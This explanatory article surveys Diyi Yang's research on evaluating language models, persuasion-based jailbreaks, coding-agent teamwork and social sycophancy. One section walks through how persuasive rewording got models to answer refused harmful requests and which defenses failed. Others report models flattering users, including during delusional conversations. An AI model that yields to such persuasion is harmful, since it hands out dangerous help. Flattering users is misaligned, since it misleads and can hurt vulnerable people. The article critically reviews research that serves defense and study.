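# Diyi Yang's research on language models and the people who use them

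## Yang's research program and her case for human-centered evaluation

Diyi Yang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies language models as participants in human communication. She leads the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, which draws on machine learning, linguistics and social science. Her field, natural language processing (NLP), develops programs that handle human speech and writing. Much of her recent work is about how to evaluate language models. She and her co-authors argue that developers should judge a model by how people experience it and how it affects their lives, as well as by the quality of its outputs.

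Yang came to language models from the study of online groups. She did her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University from 2013 to 2019, under Robert Kraut and Eduard Hovy. Her thesis, *Identify, Recommend, and Configure Social Roles in Online Communities*, proposed combining text analysis with social science to identify the roles volunteers take on, and then matching people to suitable tasks. In *Seekers, Providers, Welcomers, and Storytellers* (2019), Yang, Kraut and colleagues carried out the first step, identifying roles, in the American Cancer Society's online support network, which had 66,246 registered users. By grouping members' behavior statistically, they found eleven roles, such as welcomer and story sharer. Members often moved from asking for help to offering it. Another 2019 paper, which Yang presented in a lecture the following year, modeled persuasion in requests for crowdfunded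 loans. She later co-wrote a study on persuading language models to drop their refusals.

Yang moved to Stanford in September 2022 after three years at Georgia Tech, according to her Stanford page. ICLR's *2026 Organizing Committee* lists her as a program chair of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Stanford Engineering's profile *Diyi Yang on language, computers, and societal impact* describes two lines of work in her lab. One adapts models to varieties of English they handle badly, including African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The other builds applications, including a practice platform for novice counselors that the group later tested in a trial.

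### How human ratings enter a model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. It first learns to predict the next word in text that comes mostly from the web. This makes the model fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers hire people to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs by quality. In one common method, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Developers then train the LLM to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

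Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the annotators' judgments therefore become the "human preferences" that the finished model reflects. They add that the annotators seldom choose the standard they apply, and that a project manager or client often decides which values take priority. The people whose preferences shape a model may have little in common with those who will use it.

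Models have also replaced people for some of the rating. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs, and it costs far less than a panel of people. On some tasks its scores generally agree with those of human experts. But Ziems and colleagues list systematic faults: LLM judges favor their own outputs, apply criteria inconsistently, and show human biases such as deference to authority. One remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury of several models, though a jury can only correct errors that its members do not share.

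### Social awareness

Social awareness is the idea that unites Yang's program. Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, a position paper that *Computational Linguistics* accepted in February 2025. They argue that NLP's familiar problems of bias, poor evaluation and risk all arise because researchers have treated language as an abstract system of words and grammar and neglected the social setting in which people use it.

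They divide that setting into social factors, interaction and implication. Social factors are who is speaking to whom, their relationship, the context, the norms that apply and the goal. Interaction covers the exchanges between people and systems, where even knowing when to speak and when to stay silent takes some social awareness. Implication is a system's effects on society, from reinforcing stereotypes to displacing workers. Socially aware language technology would take account of all three.

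The authors illustrate each of the three problems. Commercial translation systems fail to account for the writer when they introduce stylistic biases into the texts they translate. On evaluation, the authors criticize researchers who give LLMs personality questionnaires, because the models' answers are inconsistent and the tests assume a human respondent whose answers come from a stable inner life. Their example of risk is a chatbot that tells a suicidal user to kill themselves, a reply that may be grammatical and fit the conversation's wording.

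The paper offers no experiment to test its claim that these troubles have a common cause. Some could have narrower causes. A model may handle a dialect badly simply because its training text contains little of it, and more data might fix this without giving the model a general grasp of social context. The authors also decline to take a moral stance, because what benefits one group may harm another and countries will differ. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it is hard to reconcile with the suicide example, where they clearly think one kind of reply is wrong. The paper gives developers who must choose between conflicting norms a list of things to consider but no way to rank them.

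### Testing outputs, experience and effects on society

The May 2026 survey by Ziems and colleagues, with Yang among its more than fifty co-authors, applies this outlook in its advice on testing. Its evaluation chapter distinguishes three levels: what a model produces, how people experience it, and how it affects society.

Most existing tests evaluate a model's outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and many resemble school exams, with multiple-choice questions, math problems, or pieces of code to write. Yang and her coauthors accept that benchmarks are useful, but object that an exam reduces complicated behavior to one number and measures the model in isolation, while in practice people use it as a collaborator over many steps. Exam questions also often end up in the web text on which later models train, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Automatic scoring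 formulas have problems too. BLEU, a long-standing measure for translation, counts matches with a reference text, so it gives a good paraphrase a lower score.

At the level of experience, evaluators ask whether people find a system helpful, coherent, empathetic, fair and safe. For instance, a program for rehearsing difficult conversations should produce realistic conflicts, but evaluators should also check what its users have learned. For the societal level, the survey recommends randomized trials and large, long-term studies. In one example, some tutors had an LLM suggest feedback during lessons and others worked without it, so that researchers could compare how the students did. The distinction between the levels is unclear here, because such a trial measures individual students and provides little direct evidence about schooling as a whole.

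The concept that links the levels is ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the way a system is used in practice. It leads the authors to favor "centaur" evaluations, a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson in which a person and a model solve a task together and the evaluator scores the joint result. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents on labor-market tasks, notes that joint testing can measure how far a system augments a person. *CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming, testing people alone, models alone, and the two together. Twelve of its 15 best performers reported relying on the AI at a strategic level, and usage logs showed the strongest participants reasoning through problems with it. Self-reports from top scorers cannot show that this way of working caused their success, but they do show that results depend on how a person uses the tool,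 which a model-only test would miss. This dependence also makes centaur scores harder to compare, because a different group of people could produce a different ranking of models.

The survey also recommends studies that run long enough for a tool's novelty to wear off, since people tend to rate a new tool generously in a single session. In one longer study of a writing tool, users found it even more useful after a period of familiarization than they had at first, when novelty inflated their ratings, as they learned to customize the prompts. A short test can therefore overstate or understate a tool's usefulness. But the survey's example of a long-term study is only one week, which may be enough to learn a writing tool but is a short time in which to detect a change in someone's skills or friendships. Yang's group has since run a three-week experiment on conversations with AI.

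### Do benchmark scores predict what users prefer?

The survey's main evidence on ecological validity comes from the lab itself. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores with live users' choices for language models that accept speech directly. The team recruited 484 people who had used chatbots before and told them to ask for whatever they would expect from a voice assistant. Each person spoke a query, read answers from two anonymous systems and picked the better one. The team collected 500 votes on each of the 15 possible pairings of six systems, or 7,500 in all.

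The researchers ranked the systems by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The model gives each system *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and sets the probability that users prefer *i* to *j* at exp(β*ᵢ*) / [exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*)]. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most likely. GPT-4o had led the benchmarks, placing first on 6 of 14 tasks, but users preferred a simple pipeline in which one program transcribed the speech and a small text-only model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the reply. The queries help explain this preference, since in 77% of them speech was mainly a quick way to make a request and tone of voice added little. When people explained their votes, they most often mentioned how detailed the answer was.

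None of the 20 existing datasets predicted the users' ranking well. The best rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation) was 0.33, which means that the dataset's ranking matched the users' on ten of the 15 pairs of systems and reversed the other five. All the benchmarks together accounted for about 30% of the variation in users' choices. Only two datasets had a significant positive link with preference. One of them tested whether models could guess the speaker's age, and every model did worse than chance on it, so users were probably not rewarding that skill.

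The result is narrower than the survey's use of it might suggest. Li and colleagues stress that popular benchmarks for text-only models do correlate with user preference, at above 0.8. Six systems are very few for estimating a correlation, and the team had picked its audio models because they did best on the benchmarks. Comparing only strong performers tends to hide any relation across the full range of performance. Users also saw a single written reply, which probably put systems designed for long spoken conversations at a disadvantage.

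In *Putting HUMANS first*, a follow-up that addressed several of these limits, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) found a smaller gap. They had 776 people each talk aloud with one of seven models for ten minutes and then rate the experience. The models' average scores on 40 benchmark tasks correlated at 0.85 with overall satisfaction. When the researchers chose 100 test items and weighted them to predict the human ratings, the correlation rose to 0.98. They acknowledge that the absolute values from this method are inflated, because in each round they fitted the weights on six models and predicted the seventh, but computed the correlation over all seven.

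Still, 0.85 is a fairly strong relation, and it weakens any general claim that developers can learn nothing about users from benchmarks. Most of what the benchmarks missed concerned how the models spoke. Robotic speech, stilted flow or wordiness appeared in 56.7% of dissatisfied cases, and poor speech recognition in only 8.7%. Yet overall satisfaction followed success at the task more closely than it followed naturalness.

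### Asking workers what they want

The lab has also surveyed people whose jobs AI may change. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs between January and May 2025. They also had 52 AI experts rate what agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) could already do. Workers leaned toward automation for 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work; in arts, design and media the share was 17.1%. In 45.2% of occupations, the most common choice was an "equal partnership" between worker and AI. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. These figures are less solid than they look, partly because workers chose a level of partnership by rating how much collaboration a task would *need*,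 which may differ from how much they would like. "Equal partnership" is also the researchers' name for the middle of a five-point scale, an option that undecided people often choose. The expert ratings describe agents as they stood in early 2025, and the researchers expect them to become outdated. The survey's lasting use is to show where workers' wishes and developers' efforts differ. For example, 41.0% of the matches between tasks and companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

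### Cost, turnover and disagreement

Human studies are slow, and Ziems and colleagues concede that studies of real-world effects are often more complex and costly than tests of outputs. But the lab's own figures suggest that short preference studies can be as affordable as large benchmarks. At the stated rate of $2.50 for ten votes, the 7,500 votes in the first audio study cost roughly $1,900, before platform fees and researchers' time. Running 18 models through the follow-up's full benchmark suite took $2,400 in fees and about 1,520 hours of GPU time. The expensive studies are the ones that follow people for weeks or measure what they have learned, which are also the ones the survey rates most highly.

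Automation can reduce the expense of human evaluation. Gan and colleagues attempt this with weighted test items, and *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes automatically generated scorers that approximate human judgments on tasks ranging from text simplification to dialogue. Both methods still depend on human ratings and predict what the raters said at the time, so they cannot detect effects that those raters were in no position to notice. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls the difficulties real but surmountable and argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs them. This is a judgment about priorities, and developers facing a release deadline may disagree.

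Model turnover is a harder problem. The 2025 audio study ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-Audio, and the follow-up a little over a year later tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni. By the time a year-long trial ends, the product it tested may no longer be available. Gan and colleagues propose keeping the old ratings and collecting a few new ones whenever a substantially different kind of model appears, which could work for satisfaction with voice assistants. For slow effects on skill or well-being, the survey calls for longer studies but doesn't explain how their results should carry over from one model to the next. Findings about people, such as their tendency to overrate a new tool, will probably stay valid longer than any ranking of models.

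People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Even in the first audio study, some users liked a friendly, inquisitive model and others preferred one that admitted it could not have opinions. Satisfaction is an uncertain guide because people may give high marks to a model that flatters them. Yang's group has also studied this tendency of models to flatter, called sycophancy. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the best course depends on whom one asks and on how one defines harm and benefit. They propose involving users from the start, along with people who are affected without using the system, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with an LLM, and treating disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. This helps a developer decide whom to consult, but it does not settle who should prevail when workers want to keep a task that their employer wants to automate.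 Ziems and colleagues also concede that most model developers have little incentive to share control with the communities they consult.

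## Persuading models to drop their refusals

Developers train LLMs to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Early research on jailbreaks focused on technical methods, such as adding a computed string of nonsense characters or translating the request into a language with little text online. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary persuasion would work too. They had some reason to think it would, because a Reddit user had already used an emotional appeal to get a bomb recipe from a chatbot.

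Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech and Hongpeng Lin of Renmin University of China led the study, and Ruoxi Jia and Weiyan Shi supervised it. Yang was one of the six authors. The team tested models from 2023, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest. Social scientists have since found a similar but weaker effect in newer models.

### From loan requests to a taxonomy

Yang's earlier work on persuasion dealt with people who ask others for help in good faith. Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, gathered about 108,000 posts from the charitable lending site Kiva and two Reddit forums, one for borrowing money and one for requesting free pizza. They derived eight strategies from earlier studies of persuasive text and from theories in social psychology which hold that people either weigh the quality of an argument or decide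 by quick, superficial cues. Credibility, evidence and impact rely on readers assessing the content of a request. Commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity rely on quick cues, as when a post on Kiva stresses that a loan expires today.

Four research assistants then labeled a sample of the posts sentence by sentence. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54 to 0.62, depending on the site). Trained readers evidently struggle to tell eight strategies apart, and a longer list probably makes this harder.

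Zeng and colleagues made a much longer list, with 40 techniques, drawing on Chen and Yang's work and on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They say the techniques fall under 13 strategies, although their table has 15 headings. They class a technique as unethical if it harms the person being persuaded. Nine are unethical by this definition, including threats and false promises, and the other 31 are ethical, including appeals to evidence or shared values.

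Each technique has a name, a definition and an example in which someone tries to get a smoker to quit. For "logical appeal," the plain request "Please quit smoking" becomes a short argument for quitting: smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes, and quitting reverses some of the damage.

### How the team tested persuasion

The attack applied the same kind of rewriting to harmful requests. A language model reworded each request using one technique while keeping its purpose, and the team sent the result to the target model as a single message. GPT-4 then judged how harmful the reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The team counted only a 5 as a jailbreak, so it recorded partly helpful answers as refusals. In a 2023 study co-written by Zeng and Jia, this judge had agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.79).

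The first round tested only GPT-3.5. It used 42 requests from 14 risk categories, which were based on OpenAI's usage policies, and 33,600 persuasive rewordings of those requests. The model refused all the plain requests, but some persuasive versions succeeded in every category. The techniques that worked varied with the subject of the request, so a developer could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

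The main test used 50 harmful requests and five models. Each trial went through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt got an answer with the top harm score within a set number of trials. After three trials, the rate was 68% for Meta's Llama-2 (the small 7-billion-parameter version), 86% for GPT-3.5, 88% for GPT-4, and 0% for Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. After ten trials, it was at least 92% for Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

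The team also ran four existing automated attacks for comparison. Persuasion did better than all of them on Llama-2 and GPT-4, and tied with the best on GPT-3.5. Three of those attacks need access to a model's internals, so for the GPT models the team had to reuse prompts computed on open models, which somewhat favors persuasion in the comparison.

### What a success rate of 92% means

Ten trials allow up to 400 attempts at each request. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a hypothetical *p* of 1%, the overall success rate would be about 33% after one trial of 40 attempts, 70% after three trials and 98% after ten. A model that refused 99% of persuasive messages could therefore still look almost defenseless by this measure.

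Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others and the techniques repeat from trial to trial. Some pairings of technique and subject also worked often, succeeding on GPT-3.5 more than 60% of the time in the first round. Repeated attempts don't guarantee success, though. Over three trials, each Claude model faced 120 attempts at each of 50 requests, or 6,000 in all, and never gave an answer with the top harm score. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain this, but they did not test the idea. They also note that Claude models had other weaknesses, notably to elaborate fictional scenarios.

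The budget was meant to imitate a persistent person with no technical skill, but a language model trained for the task wrote the messages, and few people would write 400 of them. The authors concede that persuasion is hard for most people and that the risk of an attack by millions of users is relatively low, which fits awkwardly with their emphasis on everyday users. The experiment shows that fluent, readable language can undo a refusal, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users would succeed.

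### Are stronger models easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues also propose that more capable models may be more vulnerable to persuasion, at least within a model family that is susceptible to it at all, because they understand persuasive language better. Their evidence is that GPT-4 complied with more requests than GPT-3.5 within one trial and within three. But the gap at three trials, 88% to 86%, is one request out of 50, and at ten trials GPT-3.5 leads by one request, 94% to 92%. GPT-4's lead after one trial may reflect a real difference in how quickly the two models comply, but it comes from the same 50 requests and a single pair of models.

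The defense results give the idea somewhat better support. When the team instructed the models to resist persuasion, the ten-trial success rate fell to 12% on GPT-3.5 but only to 38% on GPT-4, a gap of 13 requests. Breaking words into odd fragments also did clearly worse on GPT-4, by seven requests, as did having a model judge whether a reply is harmful, by nine. With each of the other seven defenses, the two models differed by only one or two requests, in either direction.

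### Defenses and what they cost

The team tried defenses that leave the model itself unchanged. To see how much each one worsened GPT-4's answers in ordinary use, they measured its general quality on MT-bench, a set of everyday questions and follow-ups. A judge model scores the answers out of 10.

| Defense on GPT-4 | Attack success, ten trials | MT-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8.97 |
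| Rephrasing the prompt | 60% | 7.99 |
| Breaking words into odd fragments | 76% | 8.75 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 38% | 8.85 |
| Untrained summarizer | 46% | 6.51 |
| Trained summarizer | 2% | 6.65 |

Rephrasing does little because it keeps the persuasive argument. The summarizers reduce a message to its core request before it reaches the target model, leaving a request that the model already refuses. But summaries also lose things that ordinary users put in their messages, which is probably why quality falls so far. The instruction told the model that it was a helpful assistant, not easily persuaded, and able to tell right from wrong. It barely reduced quality but left more than a third of the requests open to attack.

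The 2% is also a best case. The team trained this summarizer on persuasive prompts produced by the same process as the attack, and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

These defenses also worked against the other automated attacks. For example, the instruction to resist persuasion cut the success rate of the nonsense-string attack on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues take this as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation, at least for that attack, is that a nonsense string has to be computed for particular conditions, so changing the instructions around it may break it for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

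### Disclosure and limits

The team told Meta and OpenAI about the findings before publication and warned that the prompts might soon stop working. They published the taxonomy but withheld the model that wrote the persuasive prompts. At first, they gave the prompts only to researchers who applied. In October 2024 they reported that the attack had become less effective and released the data more openly. Zeng and colleagues won the Best Social Impact Paper Award for the study at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in NLP.

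The design's most important limit is that each attempt was a single message. People usually persuade each other over several turns, and some of the 40 techniques hardly make sense in one message. "Foot in the door," for instance, means making a small request first and a larger one later. The authors did not know whether a longer conversation would make a model more likely to comply, or less likely once it had refused. They also left open how much real harm the answers could do, since some of the information is available through a web search and its danger depends on who is asking.

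### Persuasion and newer models

The best later evidence comes from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs working with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose work was also a source for the 2024 taxonomy. The team tested his seven principles of influence: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (shared identity). They first asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied about 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% with it.

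Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) later ran a stricter test in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, for help making six regulated substances. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

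The matched controls improve on the 2024 design, which compared persuasive prompts with bare requests, by making it possible to separate the effect of a social cue from that of a longer message with more context. The researchers picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so percentages such as 51.3% do not show how models treat requests in general, especially those they reliably refuse. The researchers also counted answers as compliant even if they left out quantities or temperatures, whereas Zeng and colleagues would have scored such partial answers as refusals.

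For the same reasons, the drop from 92% in 2024 to 51.3% in 2026 does not measure progress. The 92% is the share of requests that a model complied with at least once in up to 400 attempts, while the 51.3% is the share of single conversations in which a model complied. If the Wharton team had counted a substance as a success whenever a model answered in any of 500 conversations, even the control prompts would probably have scored very high.

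Between the Wharton team's own two studies, the effect shrank from about 40 percentage points to 16. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer models' greater resistance and partly to the easier request in the first study, where many conversations only asked for an insult. The two studies cannot separate these causes, but there is other evidence of resistance. The models sometimes identified a tactic in their written reasoning, such as the user trying to flatter them.

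Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply much less often when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to disguise some of its cues. This complicates the idea that better understanding makes a model easier to persuade, since it also helps the model notice the tactic. The 16-point effect therefore comes from prompts adapted to avoid detection, and more obvious attempts might have worked less well than no persuasion at all. The team tested only in English, and small changes of wording could alter the results. Meincke nevertheless told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely.

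Nobody has established why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues think the most likely reason is that models learn patterns such as deferring to experts and returning favors from human writing, which is full of them. Training on human ratings may then reinforce these patterns by rewarding cooperative replies. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favored it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This observation is informal, but it fits the explanation.

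Some of what the 2024 taxonomy calls persuasion may work because the model treats the user's claims as true. If a user claims a professional purpose, that purpose would sometimes justify an answer if it were real, and the model usually can't check. Making the model less responsive to flattery or urgency would not solve this problem. If it discounted every stated purpose, it would penalize users who are telling the truth.

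## How models misread the people they talk to

Yang's group has also studied the social skills of language models themselves, such as whether they check what a user means and how well they work with a partner. Its most detailed study on this subject is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm users without good reason.

### Checking and coordinating

People in conversation keep checking that they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three ways of doing this: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and signaling understanding with a phrase such as "I see." They took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charitable donations. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far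 and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the human and machine messages for the three behaviors.

On average, the model was 77.5% less likely than people to use these checks, but the gap varied widely by setting. In emotional support, it asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of messages, compared with 27.9% for people. In English lessons, the two rates were nearly equal. When told to ask more questions, the model asked more than people did, and mostly at different moments.

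In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents cooperate. Each of their 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same stretch of code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messaging reduced clashes over which lines to edit but did not significantly raise the success rate. In 50 failed attempts that the team read closely, the most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent carried on as if its partner's announced changes did not exist.

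Yang told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), that the bottleneck was social intelligence, not coding skill. Later results complicate this. In May 2026 the project's update, CooperBench (2026), reported that pairs of GPT-5.5 agents with shared version control succeeded 51% of the time, against 56% for one agent. Pairs with a shared notepad and, like human teams, a designated lead and a shared task list reached 61%. *Relic* (2026), a system for organizing agents, had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 tasks, ordinary pairs succeeded 13 times, a single agent 26 times and organized pairs 28 times. Unorganized pairs of a newer model could still do badly, but better organization closed the gap without any change to the model's social skills.

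### Asking a model what it assumes

Sycophancy can be about facts, as when a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. Social sycophancy is about the user's actions, feelings or framing of a situation. An earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, divides social sycophancy into three kinds: validation (comforting users and endorsing their feelings), indirectness (offering vague suggestions instead of clear guidance) and framing (accepting a doubtful premise).

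In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, with Yang as last author, propose that models flatter people because they misjudge what people want. Someone who asks "Am I in the wrong?" may want an honest assessment, but the model responds as if they wanted reassurance. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand, without claiming that models hold beliefs.

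Their method first asks the model, before it answers a message, to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user and give each a probability. One message came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The writer had been parking in supermarket spaces reserved for groups such as expectant mothers. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the writer was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 0.3 that they wanted justification, and 0.2 that they resented social rules.

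The team tested the models on 500 messages from each of six datasets. Three datasets contained personal questions: requests for advice, accounts of conflicts, and forum posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. For these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the assumptions, compared with 2% for a sample of general chatbot use.

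A common assumption can still be correct. People who ask strangers whether they behaved badly often do want reassurance. When crowdworkers chose the best of GPT-4o's three guesses about a user, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average. The phrase count measures what models say about users, so other evidence is needed to show that models misread them.

### Nine scores and eight transcripts

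Free-form descriptions are hard to compare, so the researchers also had models score nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1. They expected six to go with more sycophancy: that the user wants emotional support, validation, companionship or a sense of belonging, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model does. They expected the other three to go with less: that the user wants information, practical help or an objective view. Five of the nine come from a psychological classification of the support people seek, and the team added the rest.

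The three best models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 70B) agreed fairly well with human annotators' scores. Their AUC averaged about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher score to a message that people scored high than to one they scored low.

The team then applied the nine scores to eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in delusional conversations with chatbots. All three models scored the first group of assumptions, especially the wishes for emotional support, belonging and companionship, well above the second. With GPT-4o and Gemini, scores for the first group rose as the conversations went on. With Llama, scores for both groups fell, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may be because Llama has trouble with long texts.

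The study included only six people, and the models scored conversations that had already taken place. It also had no matching set of long, harmless conversations, so the rise may be typical of any long personal exchange. In 180 simulated conversations, scores for emotional support, companionship and belonging rose on all three models, but the score for validation-seeking fell on two of them and showed no trend on GPT-4o. A growing assumption that the user wants validation therefore probably doesn't fully explain delusional spirals.

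### Reading an assumption from inside the model

What a model writes about a user may have little to do with how it produces its answer. To look for a connection, the researchers turned to the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations over a user's message to get a single list, **h**. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts an assumption's score from that list:

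score = **v** · **h** + *b*

Here **v** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training chooses **v** and *b* so that the predictions come close to the scores the models wrote down. The weights also define a direction in which the predicted score increases. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes its answer:

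**h**(steered) = **h** + α**v**

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. In an invented example with two-number vectors (real activations have thousands of numbers), if **h** = (1.0, 0.5), **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = 0, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Steering with α = −0.5 changes **h** to (0.7, 0.1), and the score falls to 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5.

The team trained 63 probes on the activations of two Llama models. On the larger model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. Many of the probes used Llama's activations to predict scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had given. Those probes show that Llama represents features of a message that correlate with the scores, but not that Llama makes the assumption itself.

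### What steering changed

Steering toward the first group of assumptions made answers more validating and more indirect, as judged by an LLM on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering toward the wishes for information and practical help made answers less validating and the model slightly more willing to question a user's framing.

The researchers measured general quality with a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Within the range of strengths they used, steering an assumption lowered this score by at most about 10%. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered the score by more than 50% in the worst case. The researchers take this difference as a sign that assumptions come before sycophancy in the process that produces an answer. But the reward model may give flattering answers higher scores, so some of the drop could reflect less flattery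 rather than worse answers.

Contrary to one prediction, steering the model toward the assumption that the user wants objectivity made its answers more indirect with nearly every probe. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and so more direct. They then left objectivity out when they calculated the group's combined effects, which makes the original hypothesis look better supported than it is. The measure may also be at fault, because it counts phrases such as "steps you can consider" as indirect, and a careful, neutral adviser would use such phrases too.

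Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. Steering toward objectivity even made models somewhat more likely to give in to a user's wrong answer, and worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer. The researchers note that steering can't supply knowledge a model lacks.

Strengthening a model's assumption that the user wants emotional support produced the most consistent result, making answers more validating with all seven probes for that assumption. This is a little circular, because an answer written for someone who wants emotional support will naturally contain more of it. Strengthening the assumption had no significant effect on framing, the kind of social sycophancy that most affects the substance of advice.

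### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues attribute the models' assumptions to what they call an expectation gap. They argue that people want different things from a machine than from another person, and that models trained on human conversation don't adjust for the difference.

To test this, they showed crowdworkers the same questions under two conditions. In one, workers chose the kind of support the asker was mainly seeking: information, esteem support (such as reassurance) or emotional support (such as empathy). In the other, workers imagined asking an AI the question and chose the kind they would mainly expect. Some questions came from 48 matched pairs that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. One version in each pair hinted at a wish for validation ("This idea isn't dumb, right?"), and the other asked for an assessment. Another 50 questions came from the Reddit forum.

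| Questions | Esteem or emotional support, from a person | Esteem or emotional support, from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Validation-seeking versions | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit moral dilemmas | 68% | 54% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the two conditions differed in more than the listener. One asked what somebody else was *seeking*, and the other asked what the worker would *expect*. A person might want comfort from an AI without expecting to get it, and the authors acknowledge that expectations may differ from preferences. A further test made a fairer comparison by having annotators score the same texts as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI." The annotators again expected more information and practical help from the AI.

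In both sets, askers more often wanted esteem or emotional support, even from an AI. A model that always assumed this would be right slightly more often than wrong, and would do better than one that never did. The researchers say that shifting every answer in one direction is often undesirable, and suggest showing users the model's assumptions so they can correct them. A simpler remedy would be for the model to ask whether the user wants comfort or an assessment, though Shaikh and colleagues found that models rarely ask clarifying questions of this kind.

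### Do the assumptions cause the sycophancy?

Steering the model's activations in a certain direction changes its answers, but this doesn't establish that the model normally forms an assumption about the user and then flatters them accordingly. Cheng and colleagues concede that the probes may reflect another, unidentified internal cause, or that the directions may capture features of language that merely accompany an assumption.

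If a direction represents an assumption, steering along it should also change the model's stated assumptions. In their own check, this happened as expected for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger Llama model and only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one, which gives reason for caution.

The expectation gap is even weaker evidence about where sycophancy comes from. The researchers compared people's expectations with the assumptions of models that were already trained. They did not vary the training data, so they cannot show that human conversation caused the sycophancy.

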